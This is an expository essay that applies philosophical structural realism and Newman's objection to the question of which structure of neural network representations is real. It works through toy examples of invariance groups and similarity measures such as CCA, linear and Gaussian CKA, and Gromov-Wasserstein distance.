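# Which structure of neural network representations is real: metric, kernel, topological and causal candidates

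## What a structural realist about network representations has to choose

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit does a simple calculation that turns the numbers from the previous layer into one new number, its activation. For a given input, such as a photograph, the activations of one layer form a list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers call these internal states the network's representations and compare them across layers, across networks, and between networks and brains.

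Structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that science gives knowledge only of structure or, in a bolder version, that structure is fundamentally what exists. Applied to neural networks, it implies that what is real in a representation is its structure, not the particular numbers. The realist still has to say which structure, because different similarity measures preserve different relations among a network's internal states, and two networks can count as representing alike under one measure but not under another.

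### Activations as a matrix

Suppose a layer has two units and a researcher shows the network four photographs. The activations might be these:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 4 |
| car | 5 | 1 |
| truck | 5 | 4 |

The numbers in this table form the matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation in the same way for any number of inputs and units. Real layers often have thousands of units, but this example has two so that we can plot the rows in the plane. The four rows are the corners of a rectangle with sides 4 and 3 and diagonal 5. Unit 1 separates animals from vehicles, and unit 2 separates the smaller from the larger of each kind.

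A second network, trained from a different random start, processes the same photographs. Its layer may have five units, and nothing pairs its third unit with any unit of the first network. The two networks share no coordinate system, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, so there is nothing to correlate. Researchers usually solve this by describing each photograph by its relations to the other photographs inside the same network. In the first network, the cat lies 3 from the dog, 4 from the car and 5 from the truck. The second network has its own table of distances. Researchers can compare the two tables because they are the same size however many units each layer has.

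This step already discards the individual numbers and keeps only the relations between the items. But distance is one of many such relations, so choosing it needs a defence.

### The epistemic and the ontic form

Philosophers developed structural realism in response to a problem raised by the history of physics. Physicists have repeatedly abandoned successful theories along with the things those theories postulated, so it is risky to believe in what present theories postulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), John Worrall advised realists in 1989 to commit themselves instead to the mathematical form that carries over from one theory to the next, as it did when Maxwell's electromagnetic field replaced Fresnel's elastic ether as the account of light. The epistemic version of the view holds that structure is all we can know of the unobservable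 world. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a set of objects with relations on it. Two structures are the same, or isomorphic, if their objects can be paired one-to-one so that every relation in one matches the corresponding relation in the other. For example, three people of different heights under "taller than" have the same structure as three books of different prices under "more expensive than".

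James Ladyman distinguished the ontic version from the epistemic one in 1998 and argued for it. He objected that if a realist keeps the hidden objects and only declines to describe them, the break between old and new theories is as bad as before. On the ontic view, relations are fundamental, and objects are secondary or, according to some defenders, do not exist. Ladyman had modal relations in mind, which concern what would or could happen as well as what does. A table of distances between activation vectors is not modal, because it covers only activations that occurred.

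The analogy with physics needs some care, because nothing in a neural network is hidden as the ether was. A researcher can read every activation exactly, but it is still an open question which facts about X belong to the network and which depend only on how its units happen to be arranged. Both forms of realism also need a restricted list of relations because, as Max Newman objected in 1928, any four objects stand in relations of every pattern possible for four objects.

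To find out whether machine-learning researchers hold any such view, Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified the commitments implicit in published papers. A database search gave 27 candidates, which Culcu narrowed to five and sorted by three questions: whether a paper treats neurons and features as things in their own right or as mere nodes, whether it regards structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether that structure is an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. Culcu classified three papers as structural idealist, the view that structures are human constructs for organizing and predicting. One was eliminative (only structures exist) and one non-eliminative (entities exist too, but their position in a structure defines them). None was structural realist, which for Culcu means that structures exist independently in nature and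 science discovers them.

That zero is weak evidence, because Culcu did all the coding alone and chose the papers partly because a reader from outside their subfields could follow them. The five papers deal with interpretability, explainable reinforcement learning, reasoning over ontologies, and realism, and none belongs to the literature on comparing representations. There is also at least one clear counterexample outside the sample, *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which ties its account of truth in terms of invariant mechanisms to structural realism and to Henri Poincaré's early statement of it. Culcu does fairly ask what it would mean for a matrix of weights to be "true". An easier question is which features of a representation stay the same when it is redescribed, and geometry makes that question precise.

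### Structure as what a group leaves unchanged

Felix Klein's 1872 Erlangen programme, reissued in English as *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (2008), defines geometric properties as those that stay the same however a figure is moved, reflected or enlarged in proportion. These transformations form a group, which means that combining any two gives another in the group and that each has an inverse that undoes it. A different group yields a different geometry, and a larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged. Physicists such as Hermann Weyl and Max Born later took this kind of invariance as the mark of what is objective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a strand of ontic structural realism back to them.

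Klein observed that one group of transformations stands out in ordinary space, since nobody counts position, size or handedness as part of a figure's shape. In an abstract space of n dimensions no group stands out, and he called the choice "quite arbitrary". The space of activation vectors is abstract in this sense, so we need a reason from outside the mathematics to choose its invariance group, the set of transformations that count as changing nothing.

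### The candidates, from smallest to largest

The first transformations to consider are permutations of the units, which reorder the columns of X. In the example, the only nontrivial permutation swaps unit 1 with unit 2. The numbering of units is usually arbitrary, so most measures return the same value after a swap. Everything else of interest stays the same, including all the distances and the fact that a single unit separates the animals from the vehicles.

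An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the whole plane. It turns X into XQ, where Q is a square matrix with QᵀQ = I. If the rectangle turns by 45 degrees, the cat moves from (1, 1) to about (0, 1.4), the dog to (−2.1, 3.5), the car to (2.8, 4.2) and the truck to (0.7, 6.4). The distances are still 3, 4 and 5, and the angles between activation vectors stay the same. But each unit now mixes kind with size, and this can be harmful. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where a rotation would destroy the meaning of the axes.

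With uniform rescaling added, the absolute distances go as well. Doubling every activation gives 6, 8 and 10. The proportions survive, so the rectangle keeps its shape and loses its size. (Shifts of all the points by the same amount cut across this series. They keep distances but change angles as seen from the origin, and many measures dispose of the matter by first subtracting each column's average.)

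Invertible linear maps take X to XA for any invertible matrix A, and they can stretch one direction while shrinking another. Halving unit 1 in the example leaves the cat 3 from the dog but only 2 from the car, which becomes its nearest neighbor. Distances, angles and nearest neighbors can therefore all change. The maps preserve linear structure, so the step from cat to dog still equals the step from car to truck, and some straight line still separates the animals from the vehicles.

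Continuous deformations bend and stretch the plane without tearing it or gluing parts together. Klein listed their geometry under *analysis situs*, the old name for topology. If activation vectors fill out a whole surface, these deformations preserve whether the surface is in one piece and whether it has a hole. If we have only the vectors for the four photographs, they preserve only the fact that the four vectors are different, because a suitable deformation of the plane carries any four distinct points to any other four. Topological summaries of finite samples therefore have to reintroduce some information about distance.

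The most permissive group contains all one-to-one maps. On the four photographs, these maps preserve exactly what continuous deformations preserve. The two differ only when the inputs form a continuum, where an arbitrary one-to-one map can break a surface into scattered points. A realist who accepts this group can say only how many distinct states the network has.

Some serious candidates are missing from this series because they are not groups acting on activation space. One is the order of distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, often compares two distance tables by rank correlation, which, as Khaous and Wisniewski explain, does not assume that the two distance scales are linearly related. It uses only the ranking of pairs, in which cat and dog are closer than cat and car, which are closer than cat and truck. Multiplying unit 1 by 1.5 changes these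 three distances from 3, 4 and 5 to 3, 6 and about 6.7, which preserves the order. Applying the inverse map to the original rectangle gives 3, about 2.7 and about 4, which changes the order. The maps that preserve the order for these four points therefore do not form a group. Ranking all pairs alike is instead an equivalence relation on distance tables. Agreement on nearest neighbors is also a comparison of relations among inputs, and it is central to the recent dispute over converging models.

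Even where groups are available, they do not measure everything one might mean by structure. UC Santa Barbara's *Sharpening Occam's razor* gives the example of two ink blots that both lack symmetry, though one is plainly more irregular than the other.

### Four grounds for choosing

Klein showed how to restate a choice of group as a claim about what structure exists. A smaller group can be described as the part of a larger one that keeps some figure fixed. The invertible linear maps of the plane that preserve the unit circle are exactly the orthogonal maps, and the orthogonal maps that also preserve the pair of positive axes are exactly the permutations. Treating distances as real therefore means holding that the network somehow contains the circle, and treating individual units as real means holding that it contains the axes. Four kinds of reason might support such a claim: independently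 trained networks share the structure, the network's outputs and training determine it, it plays a causal role, or we can know it from the available data.

If networks with different starting weights and architectures arrive at the same structure, a realist can explain this by saying that the structure was there to be found. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) grants that this explanation is parsimonious but offers a pragmatist alternative, in which networks agree where the demands on them overlap and may otherwise settle into different, equally good solutions. The realist should expect global agreement and treat deviations as signs of incomplete learning, while the pragmatist should expect partial agreement that varies with the task. Agreement also depends on the measure, because the larger the group of transformations a measure ignores, the easier it is for networks to agree.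 Under arbitrary one-to-one maps, any two networks that tell the four photographs apart agree perfectly. A researcher must therefore pick a measure before finding that networks share a structure, and that choice determines much of the answer.

The appeal to outputs rests on reparametrization. If we rotate a layer's activation vectors and counter-rotate the weights that read them, the network's outputs can stay the same for every input. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, concludes that any statistic meant to describe the network's function must not change under such maps. Which maps qualify depends on the architecture. Many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales each activation vector by its overall size, and there every orthogonal map qualifies. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's average, so only orthogonal maps that leave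 the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place qualify. With two units, the only such maps are the identity and the swap, but with more units there is a continuum of rotations.

Parallel analysis can fail this requirement. It counts the significant dimensions of X by comparing X with versions whose columns have been shuffled independently. In one of Karasan's controls, reparametrization changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages, although the variances along the principal directions stayed the same. The argument can only rule structures out, and it applies only to claims about the function a network computes, not to claims about a particular set of weights. Outputs and training may also be invariant under different groups of transformations. As Klabunde and colleagues report, Raghu and colleagues argued that a following linear layer can undo any invertible linear map, and Kornblith and colleagues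 replied that training is not invariant to such maps.

A stricter demand is that the structure do causal work. If the next layer reads only unit 1, the distance of 3 between cat and dog is still in X, and a distance-based measure will register it, but that distance makes no difference to what the network does next. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar point through a problem posed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A state that dogs normally trigger may also occur when a horse appears in bad light, and correlation alone does not settle whether the state stands for dogs or for something broader. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between networks doesn't settle this either, and that one has to examine what later parts of the system do with the state. The causal criterion best suits the ontic realist's modal relations. X alone cannot show whether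 a structure meets it, because that requires changing an activation and observing the consequences.

The requirement that a structure be knowable belongs to the epistemic form of structural realism. A researcher never has a network's response to every possible input, only a matrix for selected inputs. Four photographs, for example, cannot reveal a hole in a surface. Khaous and Wisniewski stress that researchers select the inputs before applying any measure, so no invariance property of the measure can correct for the selection. In their tests on speech models, changing which vowel categories were compared moved the gap between two representations by more than twice the size of the effect they were measuring. An epistemic realist therefore has reason to prefer structures that survive a change of inputs. An ontic realist can accept this as advice about evidence, but not as a criterion of what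 is real, because what exists in a network does not depend on which inputs a researcher chose.

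## Newman's objection and the need to single out some relations

Bertrand Russell held the purest version of epistemic structural realism. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) argued that we perceive only the effects of physical events, and that from these effects we can infer how the events are related but not what they are like. For example, when we hear notes of different pitch, we can infer that the stimuli are ordered by some characteristic without learning what it is. Russell counted two structures as the same if they are isomorphic.

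In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman restated Russell's position as the claim that the world has structure W under some relation R, about which we know only that it exists. Any collection with the right number of members satisfies this claim. Four objects, for example, form 16 ordered pairs (counting each object paired with itself), and every selection from those pairs is a relation, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, two-place relations on the four objects. We can get a relation with structure W by selecting the right pairs.

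Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the general construction. Let R be a relation on a set U, and suppose each member of U is paired with a different member of another set V. Let R′ hold between members of V exactly when R holds between the members of U they are paired with. R′ then has the same structure as R, whatever the members of V are. The construction also works for infinite sets and for relations among three or more things.

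The result is awkward for Russell because some questions about structure plainly need evidence. Newman's example is whether matter consists of atoms in the way the London Underground consists of stations. We can draw each station separately and then draw a map on which every station is a dot. But if we know only that some relation or other has the right structure, the answer follows from the number of things in the world. Whether a network's activation vectors fall into clusters is a similar question, and the answer should not follow from the number of inputs.

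### Copying one network's distances onto another

In the network from the earlier example, now called A, the cat lies 3 from the dog, 4 from the car and 5 from the truck. A second, hypothetical network, B, has five units, one for each photograph, so the cat gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the dog (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Any two of B's states are then √2, or about 1.4, apart, and the cat is no closer to the dog than to the truck.

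We can nevertheless give B the distances of A. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the states of A and B for photograph i, and define

d\*(bᵢ, bⱼ) = d(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where d is ordinary distance in A. Under d\*, B's cat state lies 3 from its dog state, as in A, and the other pairs match in the same way. There is therefore a relation on B's states with exactly A's structure, and the bare claim that B has A's structure is true. It would be just as true if B had random weights, or if we replaced its four states with four coffee cups.

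Excluding relations that are only lists of pairs with numbers attached would not rule out d\*. Newman anticipated the proposal to exclude such relations, which he called "fictitious" because their only property is that they hold between the objects they hold between. In his example, four events are named a, α, β and γ, and a relation links a to each of the others and links nothing else. This is also the relation of having names from different alphabets, which is trivial but not fictitious. Likewise, d\* assigns to two of B's states the distance between the states that the same two photographs produce in A. It is a real relation between B's states and even yields a value for a fifth photograph, but it has nothing to do with how B works.

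### When internal states become variables

Few philosophers noticed Newman's paper until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived its argument in 1985. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, state the problem with the help of Ramsey sentences, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Write a theory as Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ), where the O terms stand for observable things and the T terms for unobservable ones. The Ramsey sentence replaces each T term with a variable and asserts only that something fills its role:

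∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ).

Russell's structural knowledge takes the form of a theory's Ramsey sentence. Demopoulos and Friedman argue that if the theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, set theory guarantees that its Ramsey sentence is true, provided there are enough objects. Russell wanted to describe a world beyond perception, but on this account he could say only how many things it contains.

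The same thing can happen to a theory of a network. Suppose that, according to the theory, every animal photograph puts an image classifier into an "animacy state", and every animacy state comes with the output "living thing". If only photographs and outputs count as observable, the Ramsey sentence is the claim that *some* property of the internal states plays this role. Such a property exists whenever the classifier outputs "living thing" for every animal photograph, namely the property of being a state that some animal photograph produces. The Ramsey sentence therefore describes only the network's behavior, although the theory seemed to describe its internal states.

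Researchers can avoid this collapse because they can read activations. They can replace "some property" with "unit 1 is below 3", which holds for the two animals in A and might not have held. They can also restrict the kind of property without naming one, but Newman required evidence that some structures do not arise from any relation of the permitted kind. Suppose we allow a property only if a straight boundary can separate the items that have it from those that don't. In A, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles, but no line separates the cat and the truck from the dog and the car, because each of these pairs occupies opposite corners of the rectangle. The restriction therefore excludes some groupings in A, but it excludes none in B, where a flat boundary can separate any group of the four photographs from the others. Linear methods have this problem with layers wider than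 the number of inputs.

### Natural relations

A popular answer to Newman uses David Lewis's distinction between natural relations and arbitrary groupings. On this answer, only natural relations count when we assess a claim about structure. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner (2024) traces this proposal to Lewis's 1983 work. It implies that B does not have A's structure just because A's distances exist among B's states as a matter of set theory.

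This is a fairly convincing reason to reject d\*, because d\* depends on a second network. It is a much weaker guide to choosing among the serious candidates, since distance, angle, and distance after halving unit 1 are all short formulas applied to the same activations. Physicists have a reason to call mass natural, since it appears in laws that work, but there is no comparable body of laws for preferring one distance between activation vectors over another. An image classifier also processes each photograph separately and never computes the distance between two of them.

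Kleiner collects further objections, that scientists revise their views about what is natural and that separating the natural relations from the rest may require non-structural vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection, raised by Demopoulos in 2011, that people can make significant claims about relations that are not natural at all. This seems right for networks. For example, the claim "B places photographs taken at night close together" concerns a rather miscellaneous group of pictures, yet it could easily be false. The claim is informative because it specifies the group and the distance, whether or not either is natural.

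### Relations that someone can observe

Rudolf Carnap ran into the same problem in 1928. He wanted to define every scientific concept in terms of one relation between experiences, remembered similarity, and then to define that relation by its formal pattern alone. But he saw that shuffling the experiences produces other relations with the same pattern. He therefore required the relation to be "founded", meaning that it corresponds to something we can experience and is not an arbitrary list of pairs. He suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic.

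Demopoulos and Friedman reject that suggestion as absurd. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, add that the suggestion would defeat Carnap's purpose, because logical notions hold universally and so cannot rule out any empirical situation. They keep founded relations but treat them as empirical. Their proposal has stronger and weaker versions, depending on whether "experienceable" covers only what the naked eye can see or also what instruments can detect. They accept that their proposal is no longer pure structuralism.

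Russell replied to Newman in a similar way. In a letter of April 24, 1928, he admitted that his statements had been "either false or trivial". He said he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events can overlap in space and time, and that we can perceive this kind of overlap. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that Russell never abandoned his structuralism. On Landini's reading, Russell was thinking of well-ordered series, where the number of events fixes the structure if it is finite but not if it is infinite, and he had already assumed infinitely many events. That may explain the letter, but it does not answer Newman, because even if an infinite number of events does not fix their structure, for any structure of that size there is still some relation on the events that has it.

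Observation answers Newman's objection better for networks than it did for Russell. Russell could not inspect the causes of his perceptions, but a researcher can calculate the distances between B's states. The claim that these distances match those in A is empirical, and in the example it is false. Observation still leaves many relations to choose from, because the researcher can also calculate angles, rankings of distances and differences along a single unit from the same record, and all of these are founded in Bueno and Meier's sense.

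### Causal relations

Newman's own solution was to admit one relation that we know directly, which he called causal proximity. It holds between two events that happen next to each other or overlap. Science could then discover the pattern that this relation forms among unperceived events. Newman acknowledged that we learn what proximity is from our own perceptions and have to extend the idea to the inside of an atom. He also acknowledged that if we can know one relation directly, it is unclear why we cannot know others. And he warned that the word "causal" is useless if it only names whichever relation has the structure W.

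In a network, we can give the word an independent meaning, because we can change an activation and record the effect on later layers. The problem with d\* is that retraining A changes its values without changing anything in B. Requiring relations to be causal therefore gives us a better reason to exclude the copied distances than that they look unnatural. But the triviality returns if we may map activations to causal variables in any way we like.

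Some ontic structural realists believe they escape Newman's objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ladyman and Don Ross argue that it does not arise for them because they do not equate a relation with the set of things it holds between. In network A, for example, the pairs that lie 3 apart are cat and dog, and car and truck, and these are also the pairs of the same kind. "Lies 3 from" and "is of the same kind as" pick out the same pairs of different photographs, but they are different relations, and a fifth photograph could form a pair that satisfies only one of them. Bueno and Meier give another reason for leniency, which is that ontic structural realism concerns what exists and not what we can know. Both points seem correct, but neither settles which relation an ontic realist should attribute to A.

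### Is the triviality harmful?

Votsis accepts Newman's theorem but denies that it damages structural realism. We can derive from arithmetic alone that 133 and 123 make 256. If we have one pile of 133 objects and another of 123, we can also count them all and get 256, and the result is then a fact about the objects. The count is informative even though we could have derived the number without looking. Similarly, Votsis argues, we can derive every structure of a given size from set theory, but we need empirical investigation to identify the one that the observed relations have. He adds, following W. V. O. Quine, that no theory can completely specify its intended relations, so a realist has to accept some unintended interpretations.

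Peter Ainsworth objects that discovering a triviality by observation does not make it important, since nobody would be impressed by an empirical proof that eggs are eggs. Bueno and Meier reply that, unlike a simple identity, the structures in question depend on how the world is.

Votsis is right that we learn something by measuring B's distances. But his analogy with counting works because counting is a definite procedure that a careless person can get wrong. The corresponding claim about B is that the distances calculated in a specified way have certain values. No measurement error could falsify the claim that B's states stand in *some* relation with that structure, and Votsis concedes that this claim is uninformative. His defence therefore supports only a realist who specifies the relation.

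### Similarity spaces of brains and experiences

Scientists who study consciousness face much the same problem. They often describe experience as a space, for instance one whose points are colors and whose distances are degrees of experienced similarity. Kleiner points out that if "experience has structure E" means only that the points exist and that some relation arranges them as in E, we learn only how many points there are. A researcher can explain in words to human subjects which similarity is meant. This may not work with animals or language models, because they lack a language or do not use it as we do. Kleiner considers integrated information theory especially exposed to the problem, since it calculates a mathematical structure that is supposed to specify what a system experiences, without interpreting that structure in terms of experience.

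In 2022, Holger Lyre proposed a solution to Newman's objection as it applies to the claim that structures in the brain represent structures in the world. According to Kleiner, Lyre follows Russell's letter in holding that we can refer directly to certain spatial and temporal relations, because the sense organs encode the same relations that hold among the things outside. This may work for some relations inside artificial networks, such as those between neighboring patches of an image or successive frames of a video. It does not cover the distance between the cat and the dog, because they are separate photographs with no relevant position in space or time.

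Kleiner's own solution changes the definition of a structural claim. A relation R must exist as a set of pairs, and the experience must also have a property that behaves as R does under variation. This means that a change from one experience to another preserves the property if and only if it preserves R. An experienced similarity between two shades could be such a property. Set theory cannot guarantee that such a property exists, so the claim is no longer trivial.

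Kleiner shows that the definition excludes any single relation that changes under every rearrangement of the points. The rectangle in A has some symmetry, because swapping both animals with the corresponding vehicles leaves all distances unchanged. In a large network, usually no two distances are exactly equal, so no rearrangement preserves the complete ranking of distances. Taken as a single relation, that ranking would fail Kleiner's test. Splitting the table into many relations, one for each distance, avoids the problem, because Kleiner does not exclude collections of relations that lack symmetry only as a whole. Whether a distance table counts as structure would thus depend, oddly, on how we divide it up. Kleiner considers it an open question whether the definition is useful outside the study of consciousness.

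### Comparing networks with and without labels

The usual similarity measures already use more than pure structure. They compare the cat-dog distance in network A with the cat-dog distance in network B, which pairs the two networks' states by the photograph that caused them. They also apply a specific rule, such as Euclidean distance, within each network. These two additions are worth separating because one can drop the pairing and keep the rule.

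The Gromov–Wasserstein distance does this. It takes two distance tables, D and D′, and searches for the pairing of their points that makes the tables agree best, without using any labels. The pairing may be fractional: a table T specifies what share of each point in one network goes to each point in the other, with every point carrying equal weight. In its squared form, and up to a constant factor that varies by convention, the quantity is

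GW² = min over T of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i and j in the first network and all k and l in the second. With equally many distinct points in each network, it is zero exactly when some one-to-one pairing preserves all distances.

A third network, C, produces the same rectangle as A but with the dog and the truck exchanged, so the cat lies 5 from the dog and 3 from the truck. Comparing A and C photograph by photograph shows a clear difference, but the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between them is zero. The distance between A and B is greater than zero because no pairing can match six equal distances to distances of 3, 4 and 5.

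| How states are paired | Relation compared | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By photograph | Euclidean distance | Different | Different |
| In any way | Euclidean distance | Different | Same |
| By photograph | Any relation | Same | Same |
| In any way | Any relation | Same | Same |

The third row shows that labels are not enough to answer Newman's objection, since the definition of d\* used them. The second row shows that labels are not necessary, because a comparison can ignore which photograph is which and still give a negative result, as long as the researcher has fixed the relation.

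The appropriate comparison depends on the question. To find out whether two networks treat the same photographs alike, we need the labels, and it would make no sense to call A and C equivalent. Using labels is less appropriate when the correspondence itself is in doubt. In 2023, Kawakita and colleagues used unlabelled alignment to study whether one person's red is another's, because pairing the two experiences by the word "red" would assume that they correspond. Symmetry limits what such a method can establish. Of the 24 one-to-one pairings of A's four states with themselves, four preserve every distance, so we cannot work out from the distances which corner is the cat. With many photographs and an irregular table of distances, there may be only one good pairing. If that pairing matches cat with cat and dog with dog, the distances alone were enough to identify the photographs. This is stronger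 evidence of shared structure than a high similarity score between tables that a researcher has already aligned.

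## Why linear CKA ignores rotations but not every linear map

A realist can answer Newman's objection by specifying a relation, but still has to choose which one. Machine-learning researchers began to argue explicitly about this choice when Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. They argued that it should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not every invertible linear map. They were arguing against a family of measures that Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) had introduced to the study of networks in *SVCCA*.

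### Canonical correlation analysis

Raghu and colleagues treated a unit as the list of its activations over all the inputs, which is a column of X, and a layer as the set of all weighted sums of its columns. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers by finding the weighted sum of units in X and the weighted sum of units in Y that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. CCA then finds the most correlated pair among the sums uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and continues until the narrower layer has no such sums left. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations ρᵢ².

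An invertible linear map cannot change the result. If we halve the activations of unit 1 in network A, we can double its weight in every sum and get the same sums as before. Raghu and colleagues regarded this as an advantage because it lets researchers compare layers whose units have no natural pairing.

### Why all wide layers get the same score

Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance has a price. Suppose that X and Y each describe n inputs with p units, where p is at least n, and that both have rank n, so that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives X and Y the same score against any third representation Z. The proof has four steps:

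1. The n rows of X are independent. Add p − n further rows that are independent of these and of each other. The result is a square matrix X′ with an inverse.
2. Extend Y to an invertible square matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. A is invertible, and X′A = Y′. Reading off the first n rows gives XA = Y.
4. A measure s that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore give s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

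The proof holds wherever the numbers came from, even if X came from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first, which lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, so the argument then needs only n − 1 units. This is Newman's difficulty in linear algebra, because a measure that ignores every invertible linear map can't detect how a wide enough layer arranges the inputs.

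Canonical correlations can also be misleadingly high when a layer has fewer units than there are inputs. If a layer of p₂ units is unrelated to a narrower layer, their average squared canonical correlation over n inputs is still about p₂/n. With 500 units and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.5.

Using more inputs is one way to avoid the theorem. Kornblith and colleagues object that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are training examples, and that it would be odd for a comparison to need more data than training did. This is a fair practical complaint, but it matters little to an ontic realist because it concerns what we can learn from a given sample. It also doesn't favor rotations in particular, since other groups smaller than the group of all invertible linear maps could also avoid the theorem.

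Kornblith and colleagues reject invariance to the still larger group of all invertible maps for a similar reason. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, has this invariance. In a network whose layers are all invertible, it is the same for every pair of layers, so it cannot show which layers are more alike.

### Linear CKA on four photographs

Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing relations between inputs instead. After subtracting each column's average, one forms the two Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between activation vectors. Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, is

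CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets it as the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices. It runs from 0 to 1.

Applying a rotation Q to the representations X doesn't change their Gram matrix, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Applying another invertible linear map A gives XAAᵀXᵀ, which generally differs from XXᵀ. Uniform rescaling multiplies the Gram matrix by a constant, which CKA's denominator cancels.

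In network A, the averages of the two units are 3 and 2.5. Subtracting them puts the cat at (−2, −1.5), the dog at (−2, 1.5), the car at (2, −1.5) and the truck at (2, 1.5). The matrix XᵀX then has 16 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Y is the same representation with unit 1 halved, YᵀY has 4 and 9 on its diagonal and YᵀX has 8 and 9. Therefore

CKA = (8² + 9²) / (√(16² + 9²) · √(4² + 9²)) = 145 / 180.8 ≈ 0.80.

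The same calculation works for the other networks from the earlier examples:

| Compared with A | CCA (average ρ²) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 |
| A, with unit 1 halved | 1 | 0.80 |
| B, where all photographs are equally far apart | 1 | 0.79 |
| C, where dog and truck have changed places | 0.50 | 0.24 |

CCA gives B a perfect score because weighted sums of B's units can reproduce any pattern over four photographs. CKA separates B from A, but B scores almost as high as the stretched copy of A, so a CKA of 0.79 means little without other cases for comparison.

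CCA and CKA both add up squared overlaps between the principal components of the two representations, which are the uncorrelated directions of activation space in order of variance. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of both components. In the row for C, A and C have only size in common. That direction contributes one out of a possible two to CCA but, because it has the smaller variance, 9² out of a possible 16² + 9² to CKA.

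### Kernels and bandwidth

The inner product is only one way to fill in the table. Any kernel will do, a kernel being a function that amounts to an inner product after some mapping of the data, possibly into infinitely many dimensions. The usual alternative is the Gaussian kernel,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two activation vectors and σ is the bandwidth. The kernel is near 1 for pairs much closer than σ and near 0 for pairs much farther apart. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so that doubling every activation changes nothing. Like the linear version, Gaussian CKA ignores rotations, because it depends only on distances.

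Varying σ in the comparison of A with B shows what it does. The median distance in A is 4.

| Bandwidth, as a multiple of the median distance | Gaussian CKA between A and B |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| Very large | 0.79 |

At the smallest bandwidth, even the cat and the dog have almost no similarity, so the tables for A and B are both close to the identity matrix. The same would happen with any four distinct activation vectors, so a very small bandwidth preserves only the number of distinct states. The group of all one-to-one maps also preserves only this number.

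As the bandwidth σ grows, Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA. Alvarez proves this in general in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. When σ is large, the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2σ²) is close to 1 − d²/2σ², where the squared distance d² is |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. Centering the rows and columns removes the constant 1 and the two squared norms, since each norm depends on only one input. This leaves the centered inner product divided by σ², and the normalization cancels σ². The result fails without centering. Alvarez gives a pair of two-point representations for which the uncentered Gaussian score is 1 at every bandwidth, while the uncentered linear score is about 0.80.

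The error shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². How large σ must be depends on eccentricity, Alvarez's term for the ratio of the largest distance to the median distance, which is 1.25 in A. Alvarez's experiments suggest choosing a bandwidth below this ratio if the kernel is to capture anything nonlinear. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) extends the result from CKA to the Gaussian kernel's whole geometry, which becomes Euclidean up to scale.

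Gaussian CKA is therefore a family of measures, and the bandwidth determines which distances matter. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), however, nearly everyone uses the linear kernel, because it did about as well as the others in early experiments.

### Matching layers across networks

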